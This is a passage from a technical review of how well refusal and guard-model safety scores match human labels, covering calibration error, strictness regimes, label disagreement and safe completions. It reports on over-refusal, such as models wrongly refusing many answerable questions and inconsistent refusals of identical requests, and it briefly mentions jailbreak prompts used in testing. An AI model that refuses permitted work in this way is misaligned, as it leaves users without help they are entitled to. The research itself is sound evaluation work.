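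$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any of } a, c, h \text{ is } 0 \\ 0 & \text{if all of } a, c, h \text{ are } 1 \\ M(a, c, h) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The system's designer chooses $M$, and the choice can change $r$ substantially. For a clear request that the model could answer correctly ($a = c = 1$) but that fits human values badly ($h = 0.1$), $r$ is 0.3 if $M$ is 1 minus the average of the three scores, and 0.9 if $M$ is 1 minus the lowest score. Wen and colleagues use values between 0 and 1 for partial abstention, such as a reply that declines to answer and then offers a guess, so neither value is a probability.

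von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, sort refusals into 16 categories under two headings. "Cannot" refusals result from a missing skill, missing information, an invalid premise or an inability to handle the format, such as images. "Should not" refusals concern matters such as the law, privacy, dangerous information and the developer's instructions. Many "cannot" grounds can be checked against the world, while most "should not" grounds can be checked only against a policy or someone's judgement.

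| Ground | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | When did George Orwell write "The Invisible Man"? | A library catalogue |
| Missing ability | Summarise the page at this web address | Whether the model has web access |
| Missing knowledge | Who won yesterday's election? | Comparing the model's answer with the result |
| Missing context | Fix the bug in my program (with no program attached) | Reading the conversation |
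| Harm | How do I open my neighbour's front door? | A policy or a panel's judgement |
| Treating the model as a person | Which party would you vote for? | A policy or a panel's judgement |

Even the checkable grounds for refusal depend on the model and the date. A request to summarise a web page warrants refusal only if the model lacks web access, so the labels in a fixed dataset can go out of date. Even when the facts are clear, whether a refusal is warranted also depends on policy. In the Orwell example, the model wrote [refuse] and then corrected the mistake, which many users would call a good answer.

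Whether a refusal to prevent harm is warranted depends partly on facts, such as whether the reply would help someone break in, but the facts do not determine how much help is too much. Von Recum and colleagues leave aside which requests a model should refuse, because such judgements vary with culture, law and personal outlook.

A request can also warrant refusal for several reasons. When Jain and colleagues blocked the category token for requests that treat the model as a person, the model kept refusing many of them under other categories. Some of these requests asked for stock recommendations, which a model might also refuse because it lacks current prices, cannot see the user's portfolio or should not give financial advice.

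Overlap between categories also splits the refusal probability among their tokens, so each token's probability can stay below the user's threshold even when refusal is certainly warranted. Applying the threshold to the sum of these probabilities avoids this.

### Where the labels come from

In CoCoNot, the dataset that Jain and colleagues used, a refusal is warranted when the request belongs to a category that the dataset's creators think a model should not simply comply with. The test set has 1,000 such requests, from five categories with 26 subcategories, and 379 contrast prompts that the model should answer. A score calibrated to these labels would average 0.73 on the test set, which is far too high for everyday requests.

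Deciding whether a reply is a refusal takes judgement too. Jain and colleagues labelled 150 replies by hand and agreed with their automated judge on about 91%. In 12 of the 13 disagreements, the judge counted a qualified answer as an answer, although the rubric called for "refusal".

People disagree more about the reasons for refusals. Von Recum and colleagues had four annotators independently categorise 501 refusals. All four chose the same single category for 27% of the refusals, and together they used at least four different categories for 10.2%. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), ranged from 0.42 to 0.59 between pairs of annotators. The researchers deliberately favoured unusual cases when sampling, and many of the replies gave no clear reason for refusing, so agreement on typical refusals would probably be higher.

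Collecting more ratings does not eliminate disagreement. *DICES Dataset* (2023) collected over 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations, about 1,900 per conversation, and still found a high level of disagreement.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) looked for the requests that people disagree about most. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of thousands of requests, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and selected 150 prompts, mostly from the middle of the range. One hundred people in the United States then rated every prompt's harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ratings varied most for prompts of medium to fairly high intended harm. One of the divisive prompts asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

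Some of this variation reflects lasting differences between people. When Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 prompts, its predictions of that person's other ratings were off by an average of 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they showed it average ratings instead, the average error was 0.254. If the variation came only from careless mistakes, seeing a person's ratings would not have helped the model predict that person's other ratings.

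Broad facts about the raters were much less informative. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, and people who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones, but demographic and psychological traits together explained only about 2% of the variance. A developer therefore could not set a suitable threshold for a user from a short demographic questionnaire.

But the raters judged harm, not whether a model should refuse. Two people who both rate a prompt at 60 may want different responses, and two who rate it at 30 and 50 may both want the model to answer.

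### What a score of 0.6 could mean

Suppose a model gives three requests a refusal probability of 0.6, each for a different reason.

In the first case, a user asks for the date of an obscure eighteenth-century battle, and the model has a 60% chance of getting it wrong. The uncertainty is about a fact, and a web search could resolve it.

In the second request, a user asks how to unlock a phone without the passcode. Suppose 60% of the people who send this exact text have stolen the phone. Each sender has a definite intent, but the text doesn't reveal it, so a threshold based on the text alone must treat thieves and owners alike. The model could ask whose phone it is, but a thief could claim to own it.

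The third request is for a cruel joke about a well-known politician. The user's intent is clear and no facts are missing, but 60 out of 100 judges would refuse. More information about the request would not settle the matter, because the judges disagree about what is acceptable.

These three cases have the same score but call for different responses. The first calls for looking something up, the second for asking a question or limiting the detail, and the third for deciding whose judgement counts. If the model refuses everything that scores above 0.5, it will refuse the history question when it could have searched for the answer.

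In the third case, even the correct score depends on how the judges' votes become a label. von Recum and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if the share of annotators who call it one is at least $\tau$, a cutoff that the researcher chooses. One could use the same rule to decide whether a request warrants refusal. If four judges come at random from a large population in which 60% favour refusing, then

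$$P(\text{at least 2 of 4}) = 1 - 0.4^4 - 4(0.6)(0.4)^3 \approx 0.82, \qquad P(\text{4 of 4}) = 0.6^4 \approx 0.13$$

The calibrated score for the joke is 0.6 if the label is one random judge's vote, 0.82 if a refusal label requires votes from at least two of the four judges, and 0.13 if it requires all four. With a very large panel and a simple majority, the score is almost 1. A model trained on majority votes may therefore be right to give the joke a score near 1, but a user would be wrong to conclude that nearly everyone would refuse it, since only 60% of judges would.

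### One score under three standards

Organisations can also have clear standards that differ. The social network X permits consensual adult content if users label it, while some communities on Reddit require posts suitable for all ages. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) called this difference strictness and built FlexBench, a benchmark that tests how well guard models adapt to it.

FlexBench contains 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompt-reply pairs, taken from existing safety datasets. Each item belongs to one of five severity tiers: benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. Half the items are benign, and each of the other four tiers contains an eighth. Only benign items count as safe under the strict regime. The moderate regime adds the low tier, and the loose regime adds both the low and moderate tiers.

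A language model proposed a category and a severity tier for each item, and human annotators checked and corrected them in two rounds. A senior annotator settled any remaining differences. Starting from the model's proposals raised the annotators' output from about 25 to 90 items an hour, but it may also have biased them towards the proposed labels. The model agreed with the human labels on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of replies. Ding and colleagues give the same figures for a separate check on 1,000 training examples, so it is unclear which data they describe. Either way, the model and the annotators often disagreed. A disagreement between "low" and "moderate" changes the label only in the moderate regime, while one between "benign" and "low" changes it only in the strict regime.

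#### Why tuning the threshold was not enough

For guard models that output a probability of "unsafe", Ding and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each regime, using examples they had set aside. The table below shows the results for Qwen3Guard, an 8-billion-parameter guard model. The fourth column gives the F1 that a guard would get by flagging everything, which is $2p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the base rate (the share of unsafe items).

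| Regime | Tiers counted as unsafe | Base rate | F1 from flagging everything | Qwen3Guard's F1, prompts | Qwen3Guard's F1, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Low to extreme | 50% | 0.667 | 0.830 | 0.692 |
| Moderate | Moderate to extreme | 37.5% | 0.545 | 0.752 | 0.812 |
| Loose | High and extreme | 25% | 0.400 | 0.671 | 0.795 |

On prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 was 19.2% lower in the loose regime than in the strict one, a fall of 16 percentage points. Ding and colleagues attribute the fall to the guard's inability to adapt, but F1 also tends to fall when fewer items are unsafe. For a guard with true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$,

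$$F_1 = \frac{2pt}{p(1+t) + (1-p)f}$$

If a guard caught 90% of unsafe prompts and flagged 27% of safe ones in every regime, its F1 would fall from 0.83 when 50% of prompts are unsafe to 0.66 when 25% are. The lower share of unsafe prompts could therefore explain all of Qwen3Guard's drop in F1 on prompts.

The results on replies are better evidence of a problem. Qwen3Guard did worst in the strict regime, where the base rate is highest, and its F1 of 0.692 was barely above what it would have scored by flagging every reply. This is probably because its scores do not separate mildly harmful replies from benign ones, and changing the threshold cannot fix that.

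Tuning even hurt one of the other guards, WildGuard, whose F1 on replies in the moderate regime fell from 0.775 with its default decisions to 0.545 with the tuned threshold. Flagging every reply would also give 0.545, so the tuned threshold apparently no longer distinguished between replies.

#### Why one score cannot be calibrated to all three

Even a perfect guard could not output a single probability that is calibrated in all three regimes. Averaging both sides of the definition of calibration, $P(Y = 1 \mid s) = s$, over all the items gives

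$$E[s] = E\bigl[P(Y = 1 \mid s)\bigr] = P(Y = 1)$$

The average of a calibrated score equals the base rate. On FlexBench, that average would have to be 0.5 for the strict regime, 0.375 for the moderate one and 0.25 for the loose one, so a single set of scores can't be calibrated for all three.

The same reasoning gives a minimum for the error. The ECE is never smaller than the gap between the average score $\bar{s}$ and the base rate, so

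$$\text{ECE}_{\text{strict}} + \text{ECE}_{\text{loose}} \;\ge\; |\bar{s} - 0.5| + |\bar{s} - 0.25| \;\ge\; 0.25$$

A score calibrated to the strict regime has an ECE of at least 0.25 in the loose one. The best compromise, a score that averages 0.375, still has an ECE of at least 0.125 in both regimes.

These figures depend on FlexBench's mix of items. In ordinary traffic, where few requests come near anyone's limits, the average error could be tiny. It would still be large for disputed requests, because the strict regime always counts a low-tier request as unsafe and the loose regime never does, so the right probability is 1 under the strict regime and 0 under the loose one.

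The regimes can, however, share a ranking. If a guard gave the five tiers scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, thresholds of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 would reproduce the strict, moderate and loose regimes exactly. These scores are positions on a severity scale, so 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance that refusal is warranted. FlexGuard, the model that Ding and colleagues trained, gives such severity scores, from 0 to 100.

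### Probability and severity

In its documentation for the Gemini models, Google warns developers that the probability that content is unsafe is different from its severity. *Safety settings* compares the sentences "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might have a higher probability of being unsafe, but a developer might consider the second more severe. *Understand and configure safety settings* gives friendly insults as an example of high probability and low severity, and medical or historical discussions of violence as an example of the reverse.

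A threshold on probability alone can therefore block a mild insult scored 0.9 and let through a question about nerve agents scored 0.1. Whether that is sensible depends on how bad it would be to wrongly block the first or wrongly allow the second. FlexBench's tiers also combine probability and severity, because the rubric considers both how clear the user's intent is and how far the harm would reach.

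The safety settings developers can change vary between Google products. In the Gemini API, which serves models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, developers can set a filter for each of five categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and attempts to bypass the filters. The filter rates the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. "Block few" blocks only content rated high, "Block some" blocks content rated medium or high, and "Block most" blocks content rated low, medium or high. These filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, but other protections, such as those for child safety, are always on.

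According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, its cloud platform gives each category separate probability and severity scores between 0 and 1. In one sample output, the filter gave a reply 0.95 for the probability of dangerous content but 0.43 for severity. By default, the cloud version of the API uses both scores and blocks content if either reaches the chosen level. A developer can switch to probability alone, which is the only option in the platform's web console.

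These controls differ from a threshold on a refusal probability in two ways. Developers choose among named levels, so they cannot set a cutoff of 0.8. According to Google, the filters also work separately from the model and do not directly influence its behaviour. Gemini can therefore still decline a request when every adjustable filter is off.

### Is refusing or answering a false choice?

A refusal probability assumes that the model will either refuse or answer. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that this binary choice is a poor way to handle requests that could serve both good and bad purposes. They gave the company's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about igniting a compound used in fireworks. The model answered the first in full and flatly refused the second, whose wording sounded slightly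 more malicious. One of these responses was a mistake: the answer if the details were dangerous, or the refusal if they were harmless.

Their alternative is to train the model to be as helpful as it can without producing unsafe content. In the reinforcement learning stage, each reply gets a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, $h$, and another for safety, $s$, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

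Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a general overview scores 0.6 and 1, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1. The rewards are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so the model learns to give the overview. It no longer has to guess whether the user is malicious, because the overview is safe to give anyone.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the replies from the safe-completion version as safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. The reviewers found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%. According to an automated grader, the safe-completion version did slightly worse on clearly malicious requests.

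GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, also tended to make less serious mistakes than o3. On prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 is a more capable model and differs from o3 in many other respects, so the new training may not account for all of this improvement.

Safe completions allow useful replies that fall between a refusal and a full answer, but someone must still decide what to withhold. OpenAI's policy prohibits replies that would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. For example, a model may describe car thieves' methods in broad terms, but not in enough detail to help someone steal a car. The model also still learns when to refuse, as well as when to give a full or limited answer. If a user states a clear intent to cause harm, it should refuse even when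 the information would otherwise be permissible. *ALTSTEER* (2026) likewise aims to make a model's replies more constructive without changing which requests it refuses.

As with Larsen's partial replies, the refusal probability then depends on whether a limited answer counts as a refusal. Suppose that, for a question about car theft, a model gives a probability of 0.1 to a full answer, 0.6 to a general overview and 0.3 to a refusal. If anything short of a full answer counts as a refusal, the refusal probability is 0.9, and a threshold of 0.5 would make the model refuse even though the overview was its most probable response.

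## How closely do refusal and safety scores match human labels?

In most published tests, the scores match human labels only loosely, even when most of the verdicts based on them are right. Nearly all of these tests concern guard models. In the first broad test, in October 2024, Liu and colleagues ran nine guards on twelve public datasets. All nine could classify a model's replies, and six could also classify users' prompts. The ECE figures compare the guards' confidence in their verdicts with the datasets' labels.

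On prompts, the average ECE ranged from 14.4% (0.144 on the scale used so far) for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first version of Llama Guard. On replies, it ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. Liu and colleagues consider an ECE above 10% poor, so every guard was poorly calibrated on average. The guards were usually overconfident. On WildGuardMix prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with a confidence above 90%.

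Each guard's ECE also varied a great deal between datasets:

| Prompt dataset | Safe prompts | Unsafe prompts | Lowest ECE | Highest ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,158 | 522 | 9.0% (Llama Guard) | 33.8% (WildGuard) |
| ToxicChat | 2,491 | 362 | 8.2% (Aegis-Guard-Permissive) | 20.5% (Aegis-Guard-Defensive) |
| Aegis | 126 | 233 | 12.0% (WildGuard) | 34.7% (Llama Guard 2) |
| XSTest | 250 | 200 | 5.0% (WildGuard) | 23.5% (Aegis-Guard-Defensive) |
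| WildGuardMix | 971 | 754 | 8.0% (Aegis-Guard-Defensive) | 28.6% (Llama Guard) |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0 | 100 | 4.4% (WildGuard) | 32.6% (Llama Guard) |
| HarmBench | 0 | 239 | 6.3% (WildGuard) | 68.1% (Llama Guard) |

Some of this variation comes from differences in the labels. Human annotators labelled the Aegis prompts under a policy with 13 categories of unsafe content, including profanity. The ToxicChat labels mark whether a prompt is toxic, and OpenAI's labels cover eight categories, such as hate and self-harm. A guard trained on one policy can look miscalibrated under another, for the same reason that no single score can be calibrated to all three regimes in FlexBench.

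### Datasets with only harmful prompts

SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench contain no safe prompts, which changes what the ECE measures. If every prompt calls for refusal, the observed frequency is 1 in every bin. The calibration error of the "unsafe" probability is then just its average distance from 1:

$$\text{ECE} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

A guard that gave every request a score of 1, even harmless ones, would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero on a dataset where every request is labeled harmful.

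The error in the chosen label's confidence behaves similarly when a guard's confidence is very high. For a harmful request, a confident "unsafe" adds almost nothing to the error, and a confident "safe" adds almost the maximum. Llama Guard's 68.1% error on HarmBench therefore comes mostly from harmful requests it missed. Its average confidence cannot exceed 100%, so if it was overconfident throughout, it flagged at most 31.9% of the harmful requests.

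A model with a low ECE on these datasets can also be badly calibrated on others. One calibration method that Liu and colleagues tried cut WildGuard's ECE from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI Moderation, where most prompts are safe.

The two harmful-only datasets hold just 339 prompts, less than 5% of the total, but make up two-sevenths of each average because every dataset counts equally. Without them, the averages run from 15.5% for Aegis-Guard-Permissive to 20.7%, a much narrower range. WildGuard has the second lowest at 18.1%, and Llama Guard's average falls from 28.5% to 19.7%. The guards' ranking on the full averages therefore depends heavily on two datasets that contain no prompts a guard could wrongly refuse.

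### Adversarial prompts

Liu and colleagues also tested the guards on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training. The ECE on these prompts ranged from 34.9% to 69.3%. It was lower on the replies to them, at 12.1% to 30.8%, perhaps because a harmful reply looks much the same however the user got it.

WildGuard had the lowest ECE on the adversarial prompts, 34.9%, and an F1 of 0.928. F1 depends only on the model's decisions, so it can be high even when the probabilities are poorly calibrated. If both figures rest on the same verdicts, most of the calibration error must be underconfidence. An F1 of 0.928 means about 15.5 errors for every 100 correct flags, so accuracy was at least 86.6%. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts, which is at most 13.4 points, so at least 21.5 points must come from underconfidence.

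This is the opposite of the fault Liu and colleagues found in general. It would mean WildGuard gave many of these prompts a score fairly close to 0.5 and was nearly always right about them. A user who set a high threshold, expecting to miss only doubtful cases, would let through many harmful requests.

How well the scores for replies were calibrated varied with the model that wrote them. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies from Solar. Each group had only 33 to 69 replies, and Liu and colleagues sorted the scores into 15 bins. Having so few replies per bin inflates the ECE. For example, if a guard has a confidence of 0.9 on each of three replies in a bin and is right about such replies 90% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated. But the share of correct verdicts in that bin can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which is on average 0.15 away from 0.9, so the guard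 would appear to have an error of about 15% there. A difference as large as Llama Guard's is unlikely to be pure noise, but smaller differences may be.

Newer guards are also less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested public guards on records of AI agents using tools and on cases governed by a policy supplied with the input. Every guard had an ECE above 30% on at least one of the three benchmarks. Some of these guards specialise in one kind of input, and they were also less accurate on the other kinds.

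### Good ranking, poor probabilities

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve existing guards with its own guard, LLaDA-Guard, on seven datasets that LLaDA-Guard was not trained on. Three datasets contain labelled prompts and three contain labelled replies. The seventh, PHTest, contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito. The paper counts content as unsafe if a dataset labels it harmful, toxic, against policy or in need of refusal.

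Most guards read a text and then predict a label. LLaDA-Guard starts from each label and estimates how well it explains the text. It hides some of the words, measures how well it can reconstruct them on the assumption that the text is unsafe, and repeats this on the assumption that the text is safe. The difference gives a score, which a formula converts into a probability:

$$s(x) = \log p(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x \mid \text{safe}), \qquad P(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(x)}}$$

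The conversion assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. The method requires the guard to account for every word, which is meant to reduce its reliance on a single alarming phrase.

The table gives results for five of the guards. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures ranking ability by averaging precision over all thresholds. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the guard gave to the correct label, so confident mistakes raise it sharply.

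| Guard | AUPRC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 0.849 | 8.8% | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.781 | 9.5% | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 0.848 | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.841 | 0.758 | 12.7% | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.828 | 13.8% | 0.48 |

Qwen3Guard ranks texts best of all the guards tested but has the highest ECE of these five. On the OpenAI Moderation prompts, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 rank about equally well, with AUPRCs of 0.862 and 0.873, but their ECEs are 26.9% and 7.1%. At a threshold of 0.5, Qwen3Guard's F1 is 0.685 and Llama Guard 3's is 0.791. A different threshold might remove much of that gap, but a user would need labelled examples to choose one. Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode, so part of its error may come from applying a stricter standard than the dataset does.

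Llama Guard 4's NLL of 1.69 is more than twice the 0.69 ($\ln 2$) it would get by giving every text a probability of 0.5. Its verdicts are far better than coin flips, but a few near-certain mistakes can outweigh many good verdicts. A wrong verdict with a confidence of 0.999999 adds as much to the NLL as about 20 predictions of 0.5. The ECE of 12.7% gives little indication that the NLL is so high.

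PHTest has the opposite bias to HarmBench. All its prompts are harmless, so a guard that gave everything a score of 0 would have no error on it. Lek and colleagues also left out the prompts that PHTest's annotators marked as controversial, which are the most likely to need a score in the middle. Without PHTest, LLaDA-Guard still has the lowest average ECE, at 7.7%, but WildGuard moves from third to second, at 8.8%, and the gap between them halves.

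LLaDA-Guard therefore has a real but modest advantage on these datasets, and the cause is uncertain. When Lek and colleagues had the same model predict the label directly, its F1 and AUPRC were lower on every dataset in the comparison. They did not compare the two versions' calibration, so the improvement in ECE could come from the underlying model or its training data instead of the scoring method.

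Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 13.9% for Llama Guard 3 on XSTest, while Lek and colleagues measured 7.7%. For WildGuard on OpenAI Moderation, the figures were 33.8% and 20.6%, respectively. The guards and datasets have the same names in both studies, so the differences probably come from details such as how the researchers instructed the guard, extracted its probabilities and chose the bins. Because a guard's ECE can vary this much between studies, small differences between them mean little.

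#### When the prompt affects the score of a reply

Many guard models' scores for a reply depend heavily on the prompt, though they should depend on what the reply contains. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe prompt and with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, Qwen3Guard's average probability of "unsafe" was 0.39 higher, and it flagged 42 percentage points more of the replies. The increases were 0.29 and 31 points for WildGuard, and 0.10 and 6 points for LLaDA-Guard. ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and replies, showed almost no change.

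A good refusal is a safe reply to an unsafe prompt, so a guard model may flag the refusal as unsafe if its rating of the prompt carries over to the reply.

### A guard with almost no scores between 0 and 1

Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) compared one of these, GuardReasoner-VL-3B, with Na's own ResponseGuard, which produces a score in a single step. Both judge whether a chat model's reply is harmful, given the user's request and any accompanying image. Na tested them against the labels of existing safety datasets.

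ResponseGuard had an ECE of 4.3%, lower than any guard's average in the two earlier comparisons, though the datasets differ. For the reasoning guard, 99.8% of the scores were at 0 or 1, a saturation so extreme that moving the threshold changes almost nothing. This is probably because the guard's reasoning states the conclusion before the verdict, so the verdict's probability mainly reflects whether it agrees with that reasoning.

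Saturation is most harmful when a user can tolerate very few wrong flags. Suppose a guard gives a score of 1 to 800 of 1,000 harmful replies and 100 of 1,000 harmless ones, and 0 to the rest. A user who accepts a false positive rate of 1% can allow only ten wrong flags. But no threshold separates the 900 replies that score 1, so the guard must flag all of them or none. Flagging a random tenth of them would meet the limit, but it would catch only 80 of the 800 harmful replies.

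Na found a loss of about this size. At a false positive rate of 1%, the reasoning guard kept only about 10% of its recall. Na does not report ResponseGuard's recall at that rate, and the two guards differ in size and underlying model as well as in whether they reason. The experiment shows that this reasoning guard's scores are nearly useless for setting thresholds, but it doesn't show that reasoning always has this effect.

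ResponseGuard was well calibrated, but its verdicts were still wrong 17.2% of the time. Its more confident verdicts were right more often. When Na set aside the least confident half, the error rate on the rest fell to 5.5%. In another test, ResponseGuard checked answers sentence by sentence as a model wrote them and stopped the model once the score reached 0.5. It interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. Each new sentence gives the score another chance to cross the threshold, so a wrong interruption is more likely than with a single check.

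A low ECE also says little about the requests on one side of a threshold. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) makes this point after testing scores on six datasets, including WildGuardMix and Aegis. If $m(S)$ is the true share of positives among cases with score $S$, the extra risk below a threshold $\tau$ is

$$E[\,m(S) - S \mid S < \tau\,]$$

whereas the ECE averages the size of the error over all cases. Imagine 1,000 requests, of which 980 are harmless and score 0. The other 20 score 0.01, but ten of them are harmful. The ECE is only about 1%, because 98% of the scores are perfect. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would answer all ten harmful requests, when the scores imply an average of 0.2.

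### Refusals for lack of knowledge

Guard models cover only harm, whereas *RefusalBench* covers questions that the supplied documents cannot answer. Language models introduced flaws into 100 answerable questions, such as a contradiction between two facts or a missing name, to produce 1,600 test cases. Some flaws are mild enough that the model should still answer. Only cases that four language models all approved went into the benchmark. The labels therefore come mostly from language models, although a human expert then reviewed 180 cases and passed 93.1% of them.

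The tested models gave their confidence in words, on a five-level scale from "very uncertain" to "very confident". All were poorly calibrated, though less badly on refusals than on answers. Depending on the model, between 73% and 99% of responses were marked "very confident", which the benchmark treats as 95%. At that level, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 68.5% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 40.6%. If the audit is representative, label errors cannot explain gaps this large.

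But these figures probably overstate how badly the models judge whether to refuse. A refusal counts as correct only if the model also picks the right reason from six categories, and GPT-4o did so for 54.1% of its refusals. If the documents contradict each other and the model refuses but says that information is missing, it counts as wrong and overconfident, even though it made the right decision for a user who cares only whether it refuses.

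The error rates avoid this problem because they ignore the reason given:

| Model | Wrong refusals (share of answerable questions) | Missed refusals (share of unanswerable questions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 4.3% |
| Claude models | 32% to 42% | about 11% |
| o4-mini | 17.8% | 21.5% |

Among the models tested, those with more wrong refusals tended to have fewer missed refusals (correlation −0.78). One would expect this if the models were equally good at recognising flawed questions but had different thresholds for refusing.

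Gondil used the measures $d'$ and $c$ for predictions of refusal. Applied to the refusals themselves, they can separate how well a model distinguishes flawed questions from sound ones ($d'$) from its bias towards or against refusing ($c$). GPT-4o's rates give a $d'$ of about 1.4 and a $c$ of −1.0, while o4-mini's give about 1.7 and 0.1. o4-mini is somewhat better at distinguishing the questions, but the larger difference is GPT-4o's strong bias towards refusing. A threshold could correct that bias if GPT-4o had a usable refusal probability, but it could not raise $d'$.

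Questions with several documents were harder. A human expert passed 88.3% of the sampled cases in this version of the benchmark, and the model Nova Premier answered 53.7% of the questions it should have refused.

### What a rank correlation can show

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* tests whether models refuse more often when they are more likely to be wrong, without using their stated confidence. Its measure, the Refusal Index, is the Spearman correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of answering it wrongly. Spearman's correlation compares only the order of two sets of numbers, and is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Answers are labeled by whether they match the reference answers in a dataset of factual questions, so a refusal is more warranted the more likely the model is to answer wrongly.

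Estimating both probabilities directly would take many samples per question. The paper uses two passes instead. In the first, the model may answer or refuse. In the second, it must answer the questions it refused. This yields four counts: refused and wrong, refused and right, answered and wrong, answered and right. The method then assumes that each question has two hidden, normally distributed quantities, one for the tendency to refuse and one for difficulty, and finds the correlation $\rho$ between them that best fits the counts. A standard formula converts it into Spearman's correlation:

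$$\rho_S = \frac{6}{\pi} \arcsin\left(\frac{\rho}{2}\right)$$

Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 questions, and would get 50 of the 100 wrong if it answered them all. If refusals were unrelated to errors, it would get about 25 of the refused questions wrong. If the actual number is 35, $\rho$ is 0.59 and the Refusal Index is 0.57.

The results suggest that models' refusals are a mediocre guide to what they don't know. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, the index averaged 0.48 for five open models. It fell to 0.24 when the test included passages that contradicted each other and to 0.32 when the test included passages without the answer. Among the 16 models in the main comparison, more accurate models were only slightly better at refusing the right questions, and the index was more closely related to who developed a model than to the model's size. The two Claude models scored highest.

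The index changed little when instructions made the models more or less cautious. Its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) averaged 0.09, versus 0.39 for the refusal rate. It also correlated at 0.85 with a ranking measure based on 100 samples per question, which is good evidence that the two-pass shortcut works.

The drawback of this stability is that the index ignores the values of the probabilities. For example, a model might get three questions wrong with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and refuse them with probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Both sets of probabilities rank the questions in the same order, so the Refusal Index is 1. But the model almost never refuses, and its refusal probabilities are on average 0.51 lower than its error probabilities. A user who set a threshold of 0.5 would get no refusals.

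A low index rules out a refusal probability that equals the error probability on every question. It does not prove miscalibration, since a constant refusal probability equal to the model's error rate would be calibrated but have no rank correlation. A low index also limits what a user can achieve by adjusting the score, because rescaling cannot fix a poor ranking of the questions.

### The missing test of refusal tokens

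No published test appears to compare a refusal token's probability with labels of whether refusal was warranted. Jain and colleagues measure calibration error against the model's own tokens and replies, and the closest later work also predicts the model's behaviour. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the probability that a small Llama model will begin its reply with "I can't". This score had an AUROC of 0.764 against labels of whether the model had refused, not whether it should have. *ProbGuard* (2026) estimates safety risk from a model's output probabilities over the first ten tokens of its reply, and checks the estimates against repeated samples of what the model writes.

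The threshold experiment by Jain and colleagues provides some indirect evidence. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 for two category tokens raised F1 to 0.946. Extra refusals raise F1 only if the share of them that is correct exceeds half of the new F1. So if the lower threshold only added refusals, more than 47% of the added ones were warranted, although the category tokens had probabilities of only 0.1 to 0.5. Unless most of these probabilities were close to 0.5, they underestimated how often refusal was warranted. But most prompts in this test set called for refusal, and the same probabilities might be too high for everyday requests.

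Guard models are a reasonable stand-in for the refusal token for some purposes. Most guards' scores, like the refusal token's, are softmax probabilities from a language model that learned to write one of two labels, and both are rewarded in the same way during training. Based on the guards' results, a refusal token's probability is probably too extreme and varies in accuracy between datasets. It could also rank requests well while being poorly calibrated.

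ECEs for guards range from under 5% to over 65% depending on the guard and the dataset, so they don't give a useful estimate of the error for an untested refusal token. Guards also judge whether a request or reply is harmful, but a policy may call for a limited answer to a harmful request instead of a refusal. Of the five categories in CoCoNot, only dangerous requests are clearly something a guard is meant to detect.

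## Why does the score depart from the true need to refuse?

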